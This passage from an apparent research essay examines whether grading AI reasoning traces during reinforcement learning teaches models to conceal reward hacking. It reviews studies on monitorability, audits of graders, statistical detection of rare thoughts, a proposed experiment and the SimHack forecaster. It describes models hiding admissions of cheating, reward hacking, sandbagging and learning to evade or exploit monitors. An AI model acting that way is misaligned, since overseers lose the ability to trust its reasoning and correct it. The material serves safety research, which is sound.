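A habit can spread this way without appearing in the text. Soubki and colleagues also trained a two-billion-parameter model on word problems and tracked 15 features of its internal activity. Features that went with correct answers at the start generally became stronger and those that went with wrong answers became weaker, mostly within the first three to five updates. Features unrelated to the reward ended up near their original levels. To counter an unwanted trait, the researchers suggest subtracting a penalty for it from the reward. If the trait were something a model writes in its reasoning trace, the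 penalty would apply the same direct pressure that taught Baker and colleagues' model to hide its cheating.

### Faulty tests that did not teach cheating

Grading errors can also be perfectly consistent without producing a general habit. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied programming tasks whose tests accept some wrong programs. These errors never average out, because the same wrong program passes the same weak tests every time.

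The experiment compared two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B that trained on the same 250 tasks for 400 steps. One copy trained against the original tests, about three per task, and the other against a stricter set of about 105 per task. Zhang repeated the comparison with five seeds and with models from two other families. Depending on the family, in 11.9% to 13.9% of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, every program that passed them failed the stricter ones, so training in those groups reinforced only apparently wrong answers.

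Even so, the models did not learn to exploit the weak tests. The share of rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests stayed flat in two families and fell in the third, and continuing to 800 steps did not increase it. On new tasks, the copy trained on the weak tests scored only 0.2 percentage points lower, with an upper bound of 0.75 points on the difference. The models already made the same kinds of mistakes before training.

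This is partly because the label "wrong" was unreliable. When Zhang audited all 2,821 of these programs in the first family, only about 48% were definitely wrong, and many of the others had failed because the stricter tests were faulty. The advantages also matter, because a correct program and a wrong one earn the same reward when both pass, so training doesn't favor the wrong one.

The errors also had little in common. On the task that produced the most verified errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, and a mistake in sorting a list has little to do with a mistake in parsing a date. Each faulty test was consistent about its own task, but there was no single feature that all of them rewarded. Zhang contrasts this with arithmetic experiments in which Egashira and colleagues added systematic errors to the checker. Those errors did cause damage, sometimes to the point of collapse, and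 the damage depended on their pattern rather than their overall rate. Random errors are much less harmful. Zhang cites work by Plesner and colleagues in which models tolerated them in up to 15% of verdicts with little loss.

A grader that penalizes admissions of cheating is closer to the systematic case. Admissions use similar words whatever the task, so penalties on a spreadsheet task and a physics problem could push the same feature. A grader that marks down one trace for a clumsy calculation and another for an odd abbreviation is more like Zhang's faulty tests. Zhang's null result is therefore reassuring about scattered penalties on the reasoning, but much less so about consistent penalties on one kind of sentence. The result also comes from short runs on models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

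### A small share with a deliberate aim

About 3% of the RL mixture for one of the two models that Reflection AI later merged into Beam taught it to admit when it did not know a fact. This training was designed to apply consistent pressure. A correct answer earned 1 point, declining to answer earned 0.5, and a wrong answer earned 0, so answering has a higher expected score than declining only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

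Before RL, the model tended to abandon its caution when it reasoned for longer. Of the test questions it had declined at low reasoning effort, it answered 41% wrongly at high effort, compared with 12% after RL. Wrong answers also became less frequent on held-out questions, while accuracy stayed about the same on questions whose answers the model already knew. The other 97% of the training mixture did not prevent the change. The 3% share is within the range that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed.

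But Reflection AI took steps to make those episodes effective. It first fine-tuned the model on examples of declining, so that RL would have something to reinforce. It then kept only the questions on which the model's attempts earned different rewards. Neither step happens when a grader applies pressure by accident. The result therefore shows that consistent pressure can work at a share of 3%, but it doesn't show that accidental exposure at the same share would have a similar effect.

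An earlier version of this reward had five levels and gave more credit for a confident correct answer than for a hedged one. The judge inferred confidence from the wording, and the model learned to exploit this. Something similar could happen in a reasoning trace if a grader consistently preferred a confident tone, whether or not the developer wanted it to judge tone.

### Whether the pressure conflicts with the task

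Consistent pressure doesn't always make traces less informative. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a way to predict when it will, based on whether the reward for the trace is compatible with the reward for the output. They assume that a model's trace is transparent at first, meaning that it describes the steps the model uses to solve the task. The reward on the trace acts on the text, while the reward on the output acts on the underlying computation. They classify each pair of rewards before training begins:

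| Relation | Definition | Example | Predicted effect on monitorability |
|---|---|---|---|
| In conflict | Text that earns a high reward can't describe the computation the output needs | Penalising talk of cheating when only cheating passes the tests | Falls |
| Orthogonal | Some text can earn a high reward and also describe the computation | Rewarding traces written in capital letters | No change |
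| Aligned | Writing text that earns a high reward makes the model do computation that improves the output | Rewarding sound steps in a derivation | Rises |

The team tested the predictions in two environments. In one, a model inserted a backdoor into code, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoor. In the other, the model tracked a coin's state through a series of flips, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the coin. A length penalty counted as a conflicting reward in the coin task, because the model had to abbreviate its working until a reader could no longer understand it. The team used both ordinary RL and in-context RL, in which a model learns from feedback in its prompt without changing its weights. Monitorability collapsed when the rewards were in conflict and stayed high when they were orthogonal or aligned.

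Whether a reward is consistent is therefore separate from whether it conflicts with the task. A reward for capital letters can be applied consistently and leave the trace as revealing as before. A penalty on reasoning about a backdoor conflicts with the task even if the grader applies it only occasionally, but it may then be too weak to change anything. The Google DeepMind team found conflicting rewards considerably harder to optimise than the others, and concluded that concealment requires strong pressure. This may explain why some experiments that rewarded obfuscation did not produce it.

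This initially seems reassuring about the companies' incidents, since grading a few per cent of episodes is unlikely to create strong pressure. If a thought helps with the task, training on the ungraded episodes also reinforces it. When graders in 8% of episodes lower the score for the thought by one standard deviation, a benefit of about 0.09 standard deviations in the other 92% is enough to offset the pressure. If inconsistent grading cancels out nine-tenths of that pressure, a benefit of about 0.009 standard deviations is enough.

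But the classification covers only reasoning that the model needs for the task. If a model writes about gaining power while filling in a spreadsheet, a penalty on those thoughts is orthogonal by Google DeepMind's definition, because the model could drop them and still describe every step of the work. The predicted effect on monitorability is zero, but the developer would lose evidence about the model's motives. Even weak pressure could cause that loss if it was consistent.

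A penalty on reasoning that admits to cheating can be compatible with the task or conflict with it. If honest work can pass the tests, the two are compatible, and the model may respond by cheating less. Baker and colleagues saw this early in their experiment, when the penalised model's accepted solutions contained more honest work. If the task is too hard to solve honestly, the model can earn the reward only by cheating, and the penalty then favours cheating without admitting it. The same grader could therefore do little harm on easy tasks and teach concealment on hard ones, so the difficulty of the tasks it penalises matters as well as their number.

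### Pressure that applies only in some kinds of task

Pressure can be consistent within one kind of task and absent from all the others. This may have happened with Claude Mythos Preview, whose traces were readable by reward code in three areas. A habit learned that way could stay within those tasks or spread to the rest.

Some habits Beam learned in training spread to other settings, while others depended on cues. Some of its tool-use tasks required the model to ask a simulated user for missing information. After training on them, the model began to ask unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. To control the habit, Reflection AI had to add penalties to the reward for conversations, including one for needless follow-up questions. Anyone reading a conversation can see needless questions but would not readily notice that an admission was missing.

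Later, Reflection AI merged a model trained for reasoning and agentic work with one trained for conversation and safety. It worried that the merged model might switch between their behaviours based on superficial cues in the prompt, which it called "split-braining". To check, it hid hard reasoning problems inside conversational prompts. The merged model reasoned about as well as before, but it sometimes ignored small changes to the prompt, such as a different output format, and needed stronger cues to behave like the conversational model. Its abilities carried over between contexts more readily than its style did. If reasoning habits behave like style, they could also remain tied to the tasks used to train them.

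A general habit has an advantage over a task-specific one when training is varied, because many tasks can reinforce it. *Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, explores this with a mathematical model of reward-seeking, in which an AI reasons about what will earn reward instead of repeating what has earned it before. The AI can use either approach in each training environment. The more it uses an approach, the better it gets at it, and this improvement partly carries over to similar environments.

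If reward-seeking works better on average than task-specific skill and carries over at least as well, it overtakes that skill once there are enough different environments. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments this takes, and the relation is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. The post warns against taking the details seriously, since the model assumes, for example, that effects from different environments simply add up and that every attempt is either wholly reward-seeking or not at all.

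Invented numbers show how the same arithmetic would apply to grading. Suppose graders penalise admissions in 20 kinds of task, and an update on one kind affects every other kind at a twentieth of its strength. A habit of omitting admissions in only one kind of task gets a push of 1. On that same kind of task, a general habit of omitting them gets 1 directly and 0.05 from each of the other 19 kinds, or 1.95 in total. On tasks where no grader reads the trace, the general habit still gets a push of 20 × 0.05 = 1. If graders penalised admissions in only three kinds of task, which seems to have been the breadth of Mythos Preview's exposure, that push would be 0.15.

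This example holds the amount of grading in each kind of task fixed. If the total is fixed instead, spreading it over 20 kinds cuts the push in each to a twentieth, but the general habit still gets nearly twice the push of the specific one. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which van der Weij and colleagues wrote with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It similarly predicts that more varied training with the same amount of computing power favours strategies that work across environments.

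Both analyses apply more directly to reward-seeking than to silence about cheating. Thinking about what earns reward can raise reward in any episode, whereas leaving out an admission raises it only where a grader reads the trace and objects. In most episodes no grader reads the trace, so a general habit of silence would spread there only by carrying over from the graded tasks, and any task in which admissions help would weaken it. Reward-seeking could still lead to silence, because a model that has learned to think about its graders might work out that some of them read its reasoning, and omit admissions wherever it suspects this. A few episodes with graded traces could then matter more than their number suggests, because they would sometimes confirm that suspicion.

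Evidence that RL produces reward-seeking is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one RL run and taught them that their grader favored one thing and their users or developers another. Later versions sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, but did not find the effect. Both studies compared earlier and later checkpoints rather than more and less varied training, so neither tested the prediction about variety.

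## Whether current tests could detect the change

OpenAI retrained one affected model without the grading, and its monitorability score stayed the same. This result rules out only changes large enough to change the score. Current tests would probably detect if a model's reasoning had become uninformative in general, but they could easily miss the loss of one rare thought. Better measurements are possible, and most need few resources compared with a frontier training run.

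### How a score can stay flat

OpenAI's monitorability score is an average over many evaluations, 13 of them for GPT-5.4 Thinking. If one result fell from 0.8 to 0.5 and the others did not change, the average would fall by only 0.023.

Recording thoughts that don't lead to the behaviour an evaluation measures also doesn't improve the score, and losing them can raise it. In the earlier example with a score of 0.72, the monitor wrongly flagged 90 of 900 honest episodes. Suppose 30 of those false alarms came from traces where the model considered cheating and then didn't. If the model stopped writing such thoughts down, those 30 false alarms would disappear and the score would rise to about 0.75, although the developer would know less about the model's inclinations.

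Tests that add a hint to the prompt can miss the change for a different reason. In the earlier example from Guan and colleagues, a monitor had to flag only 60 of every 85 hinted answers to get full marks for sensitivity. But if the model followed the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guessed among four options, the hint caused 80 of those 85 answers. The traces could therefore stop revealing the hint in 20 of those 80 cases without lowering the score.

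A falling score can also mislead. During o3's RL training, the score dropped on a test of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). But the model had almost stopped sandbagging by then, so the result mostly reflected chance differences between attempts. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) later released a new way to filter out such cases.

Guan and colleagues also checked their evaluations by deliberately damaging the reasoning of models the size of o4-mini. In one run, they rewarded traces that made the model's later actions hard to predict. Monitorability fell sharply, mostly because the traces became much shorter, and some eventually consisted of a single filler word such as "Weasel". In another run, they penalised the model for mentioning three topics relevant to the evaluations, including reward hacking. Scores worsened on only one of the 13 evaluations, and only slightly.

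They suspect that the second penalty did little because the three topics rarely came up in training. If so, there was little damage for the evaluations to detect. Counting mentions of each topic before and after training would show whether the penalty failed or the evaluations missed its effect.

The only decline was on impossible coding tasks, which invite reward hacking, so it made sense to researchers who knew what they had penalised. Someone investigating an accident wouldn't know which evaluation to focus on. With 13 independent evaluations and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, there is a 49% chance that at least one will appear to show a change when nothing has changed.

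### Counting a rare thought

Counting how often a particular thought appears is more sensitive than using a general score. If the thought normally appears in 0.1% of traces, the chance that *n* traces all lack it is 0.999 to the power *n*, which falls below 5% at about 3,000 traces. So if none of 3,000 traces contains the thought, we can conclude at the 95% level that it has become rarer.

Finding an example, however, doesn't show that nothing has changed. If the thought had become half as common, 3,000 traces would still contain at least one example 78% of the time. Detecting a change from one rate, *p*, to another, *q*, takes roughly

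traces per model = 7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*p* − *q*)²

The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm.

| Usual rate of the thought | Traces without it needed to conclude it is rarer | Traces per model to detect a halving | Traces per model to detect a fall to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 430 | 100 |
| 1% | 300 | 4,700 | 1,100 |
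| 0.1% | 3,000 | 47,000 | 11,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 470,000 | 107,000 |

Each of Anthropic's SHADE-Arena stealth rates comes from 1,800 attempts. A thought that normally occurs in 0.1% of attempts would appear in about two of them.

These numbers are correct only if the traces are counted without mistakes. Suppose a language model searches the traces, finds 90% of the real examples and wrongly flags 1% of the other traces. False alarms would outnumber the real examples it finds by eleven to one, and detecting a drop from 0.1% to 0.05% would take about 840,000 traces per model. If someone reliably checked the flagged traces, about 52,000 traces per model would be enough, and only about 570 of those would need checking.

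Attempts at the same task tend to resemble one another, so 16 attempts at one task provide less information than single attempts at 16 tasks. Guan and colleagues allow for this by resampling both tasks and attempts when they estimate the uncertainty of their scores.

OpenAI and Anthropic could easily collect enough traces. Even R1-Zero's training run produced about 5.3 million. Knowing which thought to count is harder. Searching for 100 different thoughts requires a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms, which multiplies the number of traces needed by about 2.4. Either company also needs a comparison run without the grading, because ordinary training can make a thought rarer too.

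### Auditing what the graders receive

Checking the training process is easier than looking for damage afterwards. Redwood Research proposed auditing 100 grader inputs, which would almost certainly have revealed exposure in 8% of episodes but would probably miss exposure in a much smaller fraction.

| Share of inputs that contain a trace | Chance that 100 random inputs include one | Inputs needed for a 95% chance |
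|---|---|---|
| 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1% | about 30,000 |

If 100 inputs contain no traces, the auditor can conclude only that the exposed share is probably below 3%. The auditor would need about 3,000 clean inputs to confirm that Anthropic had met its target of less than 0.1%.

Random sampling is inefficient when the fault lies in particular environments. An environment that supplies one episode in 10,000 will rarely appear in a random sample, but an auditor who checks one input from every environment will find it if it always exposes the trace. Redwood also suggests concentrating some of the auditing on the most influential parts of training, such as the end. If 0.01% of a run's episodes exposed the trace and all of them fell in the last 1% of the run, they would make up 1% of the episodes there, and an auditor who sampled about 300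 inputs from that part would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Redwood notes that before a run starts, a developer may not have a representative sample of the environments it will use. A commenter on Redwood's post recommended the software industry's usual solution, an automatic test that every environment must pass before deployment. The test could put a distinctive string in the reasoning trace and block the environment if the string reached the grader.

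### Measuring the pressure

An audit can show whether the grader saw the model's reasoning trace, but not whether the trace affected the score. To test for that effect, a developer can use the swap test that Redwood suggested, changing only the trace and scoring the attempt again. The developer also has to score some unchanged attempts twice to measure how much the grader's scores vary by chance.

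The direction of the changes matters as well as their number. Suppose a pass/fail grader changes its verdict 3% of the time when it regrades the same attempt, with half the changes in each direction, and showing it the trace turns another 1% of verdicts from pass to fail. Then 2.5% of verdicts would change from pass to fail and 1.5% from fail to pass. Detecting this imbalance takes about 3,100 pairs of verdicts at 80% power. If showing the trace changed only 0.1% of verdicts, it would take about 240,000 pairs.

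The swap test needs far fewer traces if the tester adds the thought in question instead of waiting for it to appear. Suppose the grader fails an otherwise passing attempt 10% of the time when its trace contains an admission of cheating. Adding an admission to about 100 passing traces would usually reveal this. If admissions normally appear in 0.1% of traces, finding 100 natural ones would take about 100,000 traces. The added sentence might lower the score just because it looks out of place, so the tester should compare its effect with that of an equally abrupt sentence about something harmless.

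The average score difference that Redwood Research asked for is a summary measure that OpenAI could publish without revealing the scale of its training:

normalised difference = average(score with the trace − score without it) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

If half of all attempts pass, the standard deviation is 0.5. If being able to read the trace then leads a grader to change 1% of all verdicts from pass to fail, the pass rate drops by 0.01, which is a normalised difference of −0.02.

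This measure can still be small when there is strong pressure on a rare thought. Suppose 0.1% of traces contain an admission, and the grader fails all of those attempts when it would otherwise have passed them. The normalised difference is only −0.002, yet an admission lowers an attempt's reward by two standard deviations. Conversely, a grader that deducts the same amount from every attempt could have a large normalised difference, even though GRPO cancels such deductions.

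A company could avoid both problems by also publishing how many standard deviations the reward changes when a particular thought is added. Multiplying this by how often the thought appears would give a rough idea of how fast training would suppress it, but neither figure shows whether the model changed.

### An experiment that would settle most of the dispute

To find out how much grading it takes to change a model, researchers would have to train many copies of it and vary the grading. The copies should start from the same weights and train on the same tasks. Before the experiment, researchers could fine-tune the starting model to show several habits at known rates, such as voicing doubts in 10% of traces and mentioning an unneeded motive in 0.1%.

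The most important comparison separates the number of graded episodes from their share, which requires runs of different lengths.

| | 10,000 episodes in total | 100,000 episodes in total |
|---|---|---|
| 800 graded | 8% | 0.8% |
| 8,000 graded | 80% | 8% |

If the effect depends only on the number of graded episodes, the length of the run should make no difference. If it depends only on their share of the run, a run ten times as long should need ten times as many graded episodes to show the same effect. Longer training can also change habits by itself, so the researchers would compare every graded run with ungraded runs of the same length.

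They would also vary the size of the penalty, for example 0.1 points or a full point, and its consistency. The grader would either penalise every admission or penalise 55% and reward the other 45%. In other runs, the grader would receive the trace but ignore it, to confirm that giving it the trace has no effect when the trace doesn't influence the score.

Graders would see traces in only some kinds of task, and the researchers would measure each habit in both the graded and ungraded tasks. If weak grading leaves reasoning intact, the graded and ungraded runs should look alike except when the penalty is strong and consistent. If grading a small fraction of traces can be enough to change reasoning, the rare motive should fade even when graders see only 0.8% of them. If that effect is general, the motive should also fade in tasks where graders see no traces. If training changes the habits more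 through other routes, they should change about as much in the ungraded runs as in the graded ones.

The number of runs needed to detect the change depends partly on how much results vary between seeds. Yan and Hewitt's matched pairs of models are a useful template. Across their nine combinations of model and task, their main measure of monitorability had a median standard deviation between seeds of 0.04. At that level, detecting a difference of 0.03 takes about 28 runs on each side of the comparison.

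The same set of runs can test all four factors. Two settings for each factor give 16 combinations, and four runs of each combination make 64 runs, with 32 at each setting of every factor. This works well if the factors mostly act independently, but finding out how they combine would take more runs.

A null result from such an experiment wouldn't rule out an effect in a run thousands of times as long. The researchers would have to repeat some combinations with larger models and longer runs to see whether the effect grows.

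### Parts of the experiment that researchers have run

Several studies cover parts of this design. OpenAI and Google have compared training with and without grading of the reasoning trace, but these comparisons don't show how the effect changes with the share of episodes graded. Souly and colleagues separated the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share, but they trained models to imitate poisoned text. OpenAI's experiments with different amounts of pressure come closest, although they did not target rare admissions.

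Two studies are relevant to the strength and consistency of a penalty. In *Steering RL Training*, a Qwen model learned to reward hack in every observed run, usually within about 80 to 100 steps. The researchers then penalised the attempts that a monitor flagged, or left them out of training. They used four monitors, including one with access to the true labels and one whose accuracy they had artificially lowered. This directly varied the penalty's consistency.

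*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that monitors suppressed hacking better when they gave the model more information to learn from, but that models also evaded these monitors more often. Even highly accurate monitors had systematic flaws that the models learned to exploit, so what a model learns from a penalty doesn't depend only on the monitor's accuracy. Both studies penalised reward hacking itself, whereas the dispute over the companies' incidents is about penalties for mentioning it.

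METR (2026) measured how fine-tuning changed models' controllability and found that gains on the CoT-Control tasks varied greatly between instructions and between models. The gains were largest for writing in upper or lower case, avoiding certain words and adding particular text, while compliance with two other instructions fell. An experiment on grading would therefore need to track several habits, because a null result for one is weak evidence about the others.

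### Forecasting with SimHack

Simulation could replace some of these runs. *SimHack*, published in October 2026 by researchers from Google and the University of Illinois, forecasts when reward hacking will become dominant, defined as the first training step at which at least half of attempts hack the reward. Its main test uses programming problems with a loophole that lets the model write its own version of the function that checks its code.

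At each step, the simulator draws attempts from the current probabilities of each behaviour (solving the problem, hacking or something else), weights the outcomes by their advantages, and updates the probabilities. Leaving out a smoothing term, the rule is

new shift = old shift × (1 + *ηA*) + *ηb*

where the shift is the change in a behaviour's log-odds since training began, *η* depends on the learning rate, *A* strengthens or weakens earlier changes, and *b* adds new ones. Both *A* and *b* depend on the outcomes of the latest attempts, including attempts at other problems. The researchers estimate these effects from real training runs.

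Researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then forecast the results of eight training recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model. The recipes differed in the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem. To check the forecasts, the researchers trained the larger model ten times with each recipe.

| Method | Average error in the median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
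|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the same recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |

Both methods had zero error on one recipe, probably because hacking never became dominant in it. Without that recipe, the errors are 12.9% and 26.9%. Even five real runs gave a poor estimate of what the other five would do, so comparing one run with grading to one without could be very misleading.

The simulator also saves GPU time once it has been used for three recipes, not counting the time needed to measure the starting model. Its ten reference runs took about 133 GPU hours, while one run of the larger model took about 49. At 49 hours each, the 64 runs of the proposed experiment would take about 3,100 hours, but they would actually take several times as long because SimHack's models had their reasoning turned off and wrote short answers.

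The training recipe mattered as much as the model's initial behaviour. A model that hacked more often before RL did not necessarily reach the threshold sooner, and making more attempts per problem could cause an earlier onset. The researchers used the simulator to choose four new orderings of the same problems, and in real training these delayed the onset by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orderings. If obfuscation behaves similarly, two runs with the same graded fraction could end differently because their tasks were ordered differently.

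SimHack can't yet predict the effects of grading reasoning, because its training data contains no reasoning traces. Researchers would have to separate hacking attempts that admit to hacking from those that don't, then fit the simulator to runs in which a grader penalised the admissions. The forecast would also have to track small changes in a rare behaviour, since a thought that appears in 0.1% of traces is far below the 50% threshold. But the simulator already estimates how reward for a behaviour on one problem changes that behaviour on others. The same method could estimate how far silence about cheating spreads from problems where graders saw the traces to problems where they didn't, given reference runs that included both.
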